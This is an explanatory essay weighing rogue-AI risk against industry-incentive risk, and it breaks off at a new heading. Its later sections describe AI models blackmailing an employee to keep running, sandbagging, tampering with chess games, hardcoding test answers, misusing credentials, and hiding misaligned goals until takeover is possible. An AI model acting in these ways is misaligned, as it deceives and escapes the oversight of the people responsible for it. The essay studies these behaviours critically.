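# Whether the main danger from AI is an autonomous system or the incentives of the industry that builds it

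## The two explanations of the danger

Many researchers, executives and critics of the technology industry believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning devastating harm to vast numbers of people and at worst human extinction, but they disagree about the main source of the danger. On the *rogue-AI account*, it is an AI system that pursues, on its own initiative, goals its makers did not choose. On the *industry-incentive account*, it is the commercial pressure that leads companies to build and release unsafe systems.

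The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. That month, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, as Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. The news site Zeteo also published two opposing essays that month. In one, the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that the threat to humanity is real. In the other, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Marx (2026) argued that stories about this threat generate press and impress investors, and that the greater threat comes from the companies themselves. Marx was referring to environmental damage, so the essays disagree about which harm to fear as well as what would cause it.

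The rogue-AI account describes roughly this chain of causes. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and it ends up with aims that differ from the ones they wanted, a problem called *misalignment*. The system becomes capable enough to plan ahead. Money, access to computers and freedom from being switched off are *instrumental goals* for it, meaning they are worth seeking because they help with nearly any aim. So the system behaves well for as long as people could stop it. Once they no longer can, it acts on its own aims and people come to harm.

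A harmless failure shows how the chain could start. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a robot arm that researchers trained to grasp a ball, judging its success through a single camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the lens and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the training rewarded this as highly as a real grasp. Engineers call this kind of failure *reward hacking*.

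In the industry-incentive account, the danger comes from competition. A few *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, compete for customers and investors. Careful testing takes time, and a company that takes more of it loses customers and investors to one that takes less. So even companies whose managers would rather wait release systems early or give them work that nobody can yet supervise. Much of the resulting harm falls on people who had no say in the decision, and economists call such harm an *externality*. On this account, an ordinary fault can cause the harm, even in a system with no aims of its own.

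In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) analyse a crash in early 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the brittle vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

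### What it means to grow a system

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a huge set of numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to guess the next word of a text. The numbers start out random, so the guesses are worthless. A training program shows the model a passage of real writing, compares its guess with the word that comes next, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. This method is called *gradient descent*. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model writes fluently.

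Developers then have to make the model useful. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a piece of software, and something scores the attempt. This could be a person or an automatic test of whether the software now runs. The training program adjusts the model's numbers so that whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Because the test result reflects only whether the test passed, a habit of repairing software and a habit of fooling tests can earn the same score. *Reasons not to trust AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that because developers train models to act in ways people approve of, a model's trustworthy manner is weaker evidence that it can be trusted than the same manner would be in a person.

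No engineer specifies line by line what the model will pursue. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a model summarises a financial document, its makers do not know precisely why it used certain words rather than others. Amodei compares building a model to growing a plant, where the grower picks the species, the light and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

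Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the distinction to explain why experts seem to contradict each other about how well they understand AI. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they point out that engineers write readable code, but that this code is what tunes the numbers. Someone can know a great deal about that code and almost nothing about what the tuned numbers are doing.

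This is most of what people mean when they call such a system *alien*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, used the word in the title of his September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*. According to a detailed summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), he argued that machine intelligence developed through a process quite different from human evolution, so people cannot assume that it shares human morals or would extend a principle to a new case as a person would. He thinks rewarding good behaviour in reinforcement learning works, but that it depends on the situations covered in training. None of this implies that the system is hostile or conscious.

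*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, objects to the metaphor of growth. It argues that describing the product as something that grew shifts responsibility, because people choose the data, the scoring formula and the tuning method, and control whether the system runs. It adds that being unable to explain a system does not mean being unable to control it. OpenAI gave this argument some support on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, in a post saying that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

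The objection is right about developers' decisions, but choosing what goes into training does not tell a developer what aims came out of it. Releasing a system without knowing its aims is also a choice, and that choice looks worse the more seriously one takes the word "alien".

How alien the result is remains an open question. Models learn from human writing, so human ideas of kindness or honesty are available to them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If AIs are trained on human data*, concede this but deny that it helps much. They say that monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but will still produce neither. That comparison works only if decent behaviour is as unlikely to come from training as a play is from random typing, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*,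 takes seriously the worry that training leaves a tangle of inhuman drives that merely happened to score well. He finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability.

### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the Uber crash, most analysts sorted AI risks into two categories. *Misuse* meant people using AI unethically, for instance to fake a voice in a fraud, and *accident* meant a system behaving in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the bad user or the faulty machine, and so draw attention to remedies at that step.

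Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding *structure*, by which they meant the situation in which people and firms act and the choices it rewards. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the First World War. Historians still dispute this reading, but if it is right, the trains did harm while running as designed and without anyone misusing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that changing one person's behaviour in such situations would barely change the risk. It may be more useful to study the conditions that made a disaster likely, such as the steepness of the slope before an avalanche, than the event that set it off.

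Structural risk is broader than the industry-incentive account, because rival armies create it as readily as rival firms. The two also differ on blame. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Many who hold the industry-incentive account want to blame someone. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" such power over the future.

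Hendrycks and colleagues divide the danger more finely, into four categories. They attribute malicious use to intention, the AI race to environment, organisational risks to accident, and rogue AIs to something internal to the technology. They include the 737 MAX under the race because Boeing was hurrying to match its rival Airbus, testing and pilot training fell short, and 346 people died in two crashes. They list Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger under organisational risks. Neither a Soviet power station nor NASA was competing for market share, so these cases are a reason not to blame every safety lapse on commercial pressure.

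The older scheme would class rogue AIs as accidents, though unusual ones. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a power-seeking system as a hazard unlike the others because, unlike an oil spill, it could resist the people trying to contain it. A later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), keeps misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as its main categories and lists race dynamics separately, alongside accidents and indifference. This arrangement seems better, since a race causes other things to go wrong but seldom kills people directly.

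### Three meanings of "main danger"

People who ask what the main danger is may want to know what would directly cause the harm, where most of the expected harm lies, or where action would reduce it most. A hypothetical case shows how different the answers can be.

Suppose that many hospitals let an AI system order and dispense their medicines. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the system has learned to keep its stock figures looking good and hides a shortage until 10,000 patients die. There is also a 1 in 2 chance that the supplier cuts its checking staff to match a rival's price, ordinary dosing errors go unnoticed, and 100 patients die. In both events the system's actions directly cause the deaths, and price competition is a less direct cause. The expected number of deaths is 100 from the hidden shortage (1% of 10,000) and 50 from the ordinary errors (50% of 100), so the misaligned system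 accounts for most of the expected harm.

Now suppose there is money for only one remedy. Research on the system's aims would cut the chance of a hidden shortage by a tenth, saving 10 expected lives. A rule requiring every supplier to keep its checkers would prevent half the deaths of both kinds, saving 75, so the rule about competition is the better remedy even though the system is the larger danger.

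Changing one number can reverse this. If a hidden shortage killed 1,000 people instead of 10,000, ordinary errors would make up most of the expected harm, 50 deaths compared with 10. If the shortage still killed 10,000 but the research removed nine-tenths of the risk, the research would save 90 lives, more than the rule would. The two camps have no agreed figures like these for real AI systems. Much of their disagreement is about how likely a model is to develop dangerous aims and how much research or regulation could do about it.

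Hendrycks and colleagues judge that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, but they also hold that controlling AI is a problem inherent in the technology and requires a larger share of technical work than the other risks do. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger more clearly to the system itself. In a passage that Lawfare quotes from their book, they predict that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, which would include a charity as well as a corporation. Even on this view, preventing the danger means influencing the builders, since only they can choose not to build the system.

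### Two questions to ask of any case

Would the harm have happened with the same incentives and a better-aligned model? Would it have happened with the same technology and no commercial pressure?

The Uber crash supports the industry-incentive account. A better-aligned model would have changed little, because the car detected the victim in time but its emergency braking was disabled. Without the pressure to look good, the engineers would probably have left it enabled. The robot arm supports the autonomous-system account, because an arm that had learned the intended task would have grasped the ball, while a laboratory with no competitors could still have set up the same camera.

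Sometimes either better alignment or weaker commercial pressure would have prevented the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such a case, in which competition leaves developers less time and effort for making models controllable, and one of them releases a powerful system and then loses control of it. Commercial pressure and misalignment are both part of the same causal chain here, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The same may apply to the incidents of 2026 in which companies' models broke into outside systems, including the July intrusion at the AI firm Hugging Face. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) reports that people interpreted these incidents either as careless security or as models escaping their makers' control, though both could be true of the same incident.

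Sometimes neither change helps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a group that controlled a perfectly aligned and very powerful system could use it to dominate the world. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) is mainly concerned with people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. Such a system does what its users want, so it is not misaligned, and its users need not be selling anything.

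In the question about commercial pressure, "pressure" has to mean pressure on every developer, since a company that slows down alone may only lose its customers to a competitor. "The same technology" has to mean the same training methods, because a company under less pressure might spend longer on alignment and end up with a different model. Developers can also have non-commercial reasons to hurry. In an essay passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Pachocki says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, including rogue agents. Pachocki also warns against letting this become an excuse for recklessness, but a developer who accepted the argument would have a reason to race even if nobody stood to make money.

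## The argument that an AI system could turn on its makers

The rogue-AI account rests on an argument older than today's language models. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out its main steps between 2008 and 2014, and later writers have adapted it to systems that learn from data. The argument starts from the claim that a system can be highly intelligent without having good goals.

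### Intelligence without good intentions

Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are *orthogonal*, meaning that in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of suicide chess, a variant in which the players try to lose. If engineers made a suicide-chess program more intelligent, it would get better at losing, and nobody would expect it to realise that it ought to be winning or relieving poverty instead.

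The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Carlsmith, who credits the point to the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in the systems people actually build. Some writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that a system could know what was right without acting on it. Orthogonality is therefore a reason not to assume that an intelligent system will have good goals, but it isn't evidence that its goals will be bad.

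A system might also lack the kind of goals the argument assumes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) starts from the *utility maximiser*, a system that scores every possible outcome on one fixed scale and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Controlling anything that affects the score could help the system raise it, so such a system is dangerous with a great many goals. But a system can regularly bring about a result without working this way. Grace imagines a household robot made up of a vast number of reflexes, such as raising its hands when it is in the kitchen. It could keep a house tidy without tending to look for strange new ways to make it tidier.

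Grace also doubts that the market favours maximisers. If they cause havoc whenever their goal is slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Some theorists expect goal-directed systems to turn themselves into maximisers over time, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards consistency, but not that the pressure leads to any particular result. In her example, an agent likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. It notices that it is muddled about oranges and pears and decides to value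 them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only a system that makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and that model must represent accurately enough what having power would achieve. The system need not be a utility maximiser. Developers now build systems that at least plan. In 2022 Grace could imagine a future in which customers mostly wanted tools like image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything. By 2026, Rendall and colleagues described AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. Grace's narrower point still holds, because an agent that plans how to repair a program may have no goal beyond repairing it.

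### Why power is useful for most goals

Omohundro and Bostrom proposed that very different agents would share the same instrumental goals, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computers so that it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Such a machine would harm people without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared this to someone flooding an anthill while building a hydroelectric plant.

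In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the stronger claims that agents with those goals will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument needs the last of these claims. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

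Grace makes a similar point about effort. Controlling the universe would probably help her find romance, but it would be an absurdly inefficient way to do so. She grants that an AI system might find domination easier than she would, but the argument requires it to be easy enough to be the system's best available plan, and she knows of no demonstration of that. A system with short-term goals would have even less reason to try, just as a chess player in the middle of a timed game has no time to raise money for better training.

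Defenders of the rogue-AI account can answer that Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values, which may be missing or too weak in an AI system. A person without scruples might rob banks. The answer is fair, but it makes the argument depend heavily on training. The usefulness of power makes a system dangerous only if training has also left the system caring too little about people.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

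*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this reasoning mathematically. Its main example is a tiny imaginary world in which an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One switches the agent off permanently, one leads to a room on the left, and one leads to a room on the right that offers more choices. The agent can stay for ever in any of four states: being off, one spot in the left room and two spots in the right room.

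If every state has a different reward, an agent that plans perfectly and cares only about its average reward over the very long run will go to the best place to stay. Across all possible shuffles of those rewards among the states, being off is the best of the four places to stay in only a quarter. The follow-up paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that in at least three-quarters of the shuffles, the agent does best by avoiding the off state, whereas the original theorem guaranteed this for only half.

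Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *R* is one way of assigning rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from *s*, and 𝔼 takes the average over the possible assignments. The formula subtracts the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the power of standing at either of the two spots in the right room is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

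The general result applies when one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action does, plus others. For any reward function, at least half of the ways to shuffle its rewards among states then favour the action with more options, ignoring ties. A system that has been switched off has no further options, so in many environments most reward functions favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's own scoring, make it best to avoid dying immediately.

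None of this requires a survival instinct, which answers critics who think the worry comes from imagining machines as people. But the proof assumes that the world is finite and that the agent sees all of it and always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that many real tasks hide information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it from others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, argues that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

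Another weakness is that "most" counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see all those states as much the same, then counting states is not a guide to what agents will want. The theorem is therefore poor evidence about how often trained systems will resist shutdown, though it explains how a reason to resist could arise without anyone putting it there.

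### What training leaves behind

Training can go wrong through reward hacking, as with the robot arm that only seemed to grasp its ball. It can also go wrong when the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. Thorstad describes a program that was trained to open chests with keys and also learned collecting keys as a goal. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

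Thorstad doubts that such cases reveal much about advanced systems. Many of the programs were very simple, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also tested a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

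Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, since a mind that lacked only our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image models almost never leave out the nose. If AI systems learn human values as well as they have learned faces, the remaining error may be no larger than the difference between two people's values.

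However, the comparison with faces is imperfect, because anyone can see whether a picture includes a nose, but people have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Grace acknowledges that a system that understood its situation could pretend to have the intended values while its real ones could be almost anything. GPT-4o's answer has a similar limitation, because describing the right choice in conversation is easier than making it in the middle of a long task. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

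Carlsmith points out that a system hiding the wrong goals could have reason to keep behaving well long after its release. An open grab for power might be worth the risk only later, for instance once other AI systems had thrown society into disorder.

Carlsmith acknowledges that such deception has demanding requirements. The system has to care about more than the immediate future, stand to gain from its release, and fool people who are looking for deception. He expects many smaller failures to come first, perhaps including systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and thinks that people might respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Other technologies have been restrained before. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and ethical objections have held back human cloning. But these corrections could fail if capabilities advance too fast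 for people to learn from mistakes, or if safe methods put careful developers too far behind careless ones. That competitive pressure is the central mechanism of the industry-incentive account, so the case for rogue AI already rests partly on the same mechanism.

### From capability to power

Even a capable system with bad goals might not get far. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. A new method has to become a product, which people then have to adopt and adapt to. In slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the wide gap between a model and a product. In their view, as described in the essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, greater capability does not automatically bring greater power, so safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives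 and regulation.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence that understood this would want to preserve humanity, much as people need to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without people only once machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and people would have a chance to intervene at each stage of that automation.

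Grace questions the common claim that humans dominate other animals because each human is more intelligent. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people have discovered and built. Grace concludes that a system somewhat cleverer than a person would be no match for a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

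Her comparison with corporations bears directly on the dispute between the two accounts, because a large company can do far more than any individual and pursues goals that differ from what people in general want. The basic argument for AI catastrophe seems to apply to companies almost word for word, yet they have not destroyed humanity, and other institutions keep the problems companies cause more or less under control. Carlsmith's report suggests a possible reply, that human abilities and values constrain companies in ways that would not apply to a company without humans. If so, handing a company's work over to AI systems would gradually remove that protection.

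These objections make a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system look unlikely, but they do less to rule out a slow takeover. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems could copy themselves until they far outnumbered people, so the comparison with a lone genius might not hold for long. Carlsmith points out that a system could gain power peacefully by selling useful goods and services. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that gradual effects would not make AI an ordinary tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will push AI past the obstacles that usually slow a technology down. If so, the pursuit of profit would help a rogue system gain power.

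### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith puts the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
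| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to release | 40% |
| Some released systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what human civilisation could become | 95% |

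The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith stresses that these are unstable personal judgements. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah used his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, then decided that 4% was more accurate. A long chain of premises can also make the total too low, because people hesitate to put any single premise close to 100% and because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. A reader who now takes it for granted that such systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them, but agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, gets just under 10%.

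Carlsmith's premise about incentives differs from the industry-incentive account because the incentives need not be commercial. An army or a public health service that needed planning systems would make the premise true even if it sold nothing. Carlsmith's doubts about the premise are mostly about whether such systems will prove useful, and hardly at all about whether companies might hold back. The calculation also gives this premise no special weight. Halving its probability from 80% to 40% cuts the product to about 2.6%, but halving the probability of any other premise would have the same effect.

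Competition matters more in the next two premises. Carlsmith thinks that some developers may knowingly release unsafe systems because outsiders bear much of the harm, and that others will feel pressure to do the same or fall behind. If weaker competition lowered the 40% for unsafe but attractive systems to 30%, and the 65% for serious damage to 50%, the overall probability would fall to about 3%, even if the incentive to build such systems stayed just as strong. These reductions are invented, but they illustrate how competition could account for a large part of the risk of rogue AI.

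### Whether care would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is far greater and does not depend on competition. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online companion to their book, they repeat that no team could build a superintelligence with present methods without causing a catastrophe. They think the trouble comes from growing a system instead of designing it, so a patient, well-funded team would face it too. People may also be unable to correct a mistake once the system is much cleverer than they are.

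Yudkowsky and Soares accept that companies cut corners, and that recklessness does not always put a firm out of business. Volkswagen, they point out, cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and is still one of the largest carmakers. But they think recklessness only makes a bad situation worse. The industry-incentive account implies that a developer with enough time, honest managers and no rivals should have a good chance of producing a safe system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect even this developer to fail, so in their view people would have to stop building superintelligence with present methods as well as end the race.

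Carlsmith's estimate of the risk rises from 5% to about 13% if safe systems are certain to be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones and the other premises stay as they are. To go much higher, one also has to be nearly sure that such systems will do enormous damage and that the damage will end in the permanent loss of human control. If every premise after the incentive to build is given a probability of 100%, the risk is 52%, which is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that such systems will be feasible and that people will have strong reasons to build them.

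Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found in 2023 that it was hard to justify great confidence in either direction. The arguments so far give good reasons to think that building AI carefully might not be enough to prevent catastrophe, but they do not come close to proving that care could not prevent it. A better method of training a model or reading its goals would change even Yudkowsky and Soares's assessment.

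### What the account predicts

If the rogue-AI account is right, harm should grow with capability. A system with the wrong goals becomes more dangerous as it gets better at planning and avoiding detection, whereas engineers usually make a technology safer as they improve it. Thorstad expects broader training to make misdirected goals rarer as systems improve, and Grace expects more data to bring the systems' values closer to human ones. Both sides could be partly right if failures become rarer but more serious.

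Well-meant projects could also cause harm, as with Russell's imaginary cancer researcher. A disaster at a non-profit laboratory under no pressure to hurry would therefore be strong evidence for the rogue-AI account, while a series of disasters only at the most hurried firms would point towards incentives.

People may get little warning. Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, but Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a misaligned system before it took control. The account is hard to test because a system with good goals and a system hiding bad ones would both behave well in ordinary use. A defender of the account could therefore explain away any number of years without an incident. Experimenters can try to expose hidden goals by giving a model a chance to misbehave when it seems safe to do so, but leading models can often detect that they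 are being tested.

The danger would remain even if a single cautious body built the system alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to be almost as great. On Carlsmith's version it would be smaller, because nobody would be pushing for an early release, but controlling a system's goals would still be hard. No one is likely to test this directly, and the nearest substitute is to see whether models acquire unintended goals when their developers try hard to prevent it and have nothing to sell.

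## Experiments on models that act against instructions

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Because a model with bad goals may behave well in ordinary use, researchers have staged situations where bad behaviour would help the model reach its goals. Anthropic ran a series of such tests in 2025 called "Agentic Misalignment". According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers placed leading AI models in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account. Under enough pressure, the models took harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running.

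One of those actions was blackmail. The model had an objective to pursue for the company, and the emails revealed that an employee who could block it was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair if the employee interfered.

The blackmail suggests that a model will sometimes do things its makers would forbid in order to complete an ordinary assignment, which is some evidence for instrumental goals. It is not evidence that training had given the models goals of their own, because the researchers supplied the objective. The result has little bearing on the industry-incentive account, because the scenario put pressure on the model and that account concerns pressure on the company that trained it.

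### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that experiments of this kind repeat an old mistake. It compares research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, when she first saw a swan, signed "water bird". Many people took this as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings.

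The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Terrace had hoped Nim would learn language, but the recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Nobody had asked how often an ape signing almost at random would produce something that looked like language.

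Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in the work on scheming, which relies heavily on striking anecdotes, often lacks a control condition, and has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. In a study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so, which is also what a model that simply follows instructions would do. Another team reported that models often cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the figure for DeepSeek R1 was only 8%, and the team's definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected.

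A menacing story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to finish a task no matter what, and also to shut itself down, may go back and forth between the two instructions. The critics suggest comparing this with a model that is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. That model might go back and forth in the same way, but nobody would consider it dangerous.

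They object that the designers of the blackmail study closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the study's own supplementary material acknowledges. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. They also object to saying that a model is "willing" to do harm, since a model can play many roles, much as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

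The usual defence of such experiments is that they show only that a behaviour is possible. A paper on an earlier test, in which a model traded on inside information and then lied about it, presents its result this way and gives no estimate of how common the behaviour would be. That defence is fair as long as people who cite the result claim no more than that. The actor comparison also has a limit, because an actor's gun is a prop, while an AI agent with a real email account sends real messages whatever role it is playing. But the comparison does count against inferring a stable hidden goal from one scene, and the rogue-AI account depends on such a goal.

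Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible. They point out that training on badly specified rewards is known to produce unwanted behaviour, and that models' training data includes a great deal about human plots. Some researchers have since begun asking where bad behaviour comes from. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* that its priority was now whether and how scheming would arise in future systems. Its stated reason was that tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current vocabulary is holding alignment research back. He would rather describe the computations inside a model that influence its actions, and how training strengthens or weakens them.

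### How reward hacking works

The best-documented source of unwanted behaviour is reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually a program, scores each attempt. Reward hacking is possible because the grader can check only something narrower than what the developer wants, such as whether software passes a list of tests.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task. It solves the task in ten, cheats to pass the tests in 30, and fails in the rest. Training strengthens whatever the model did in the 40 attempts that passed. If solving and cheating become more common at the same rate, its developers will see its score rise steadily until it passes almost every time, but three-quarters of those passes will be cheats.

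Researchers no longer need contrived scenarios to see models act against instructions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists ways current systems routinely try to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program, training on the test questions and downplaying problems. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from Redwood, adds that on difficult tasks models sometimes delete files or use credentials they shouldn't, though its author had seen this only occasionally in his own work.

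None of this requires the model to have any idea of a reward. A model could have learned to skip difficult tests, a habit that would be useless in a task without tests. A model that is *reward-seeking* represents its grader in some way and adjusts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to like, so it can use the same strategy in tasks it has never seen. Reward-seeking is closer to the rogue-AI account because pleasing the grader is a general aim that the developer did not choose.

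### Models that side with their grader

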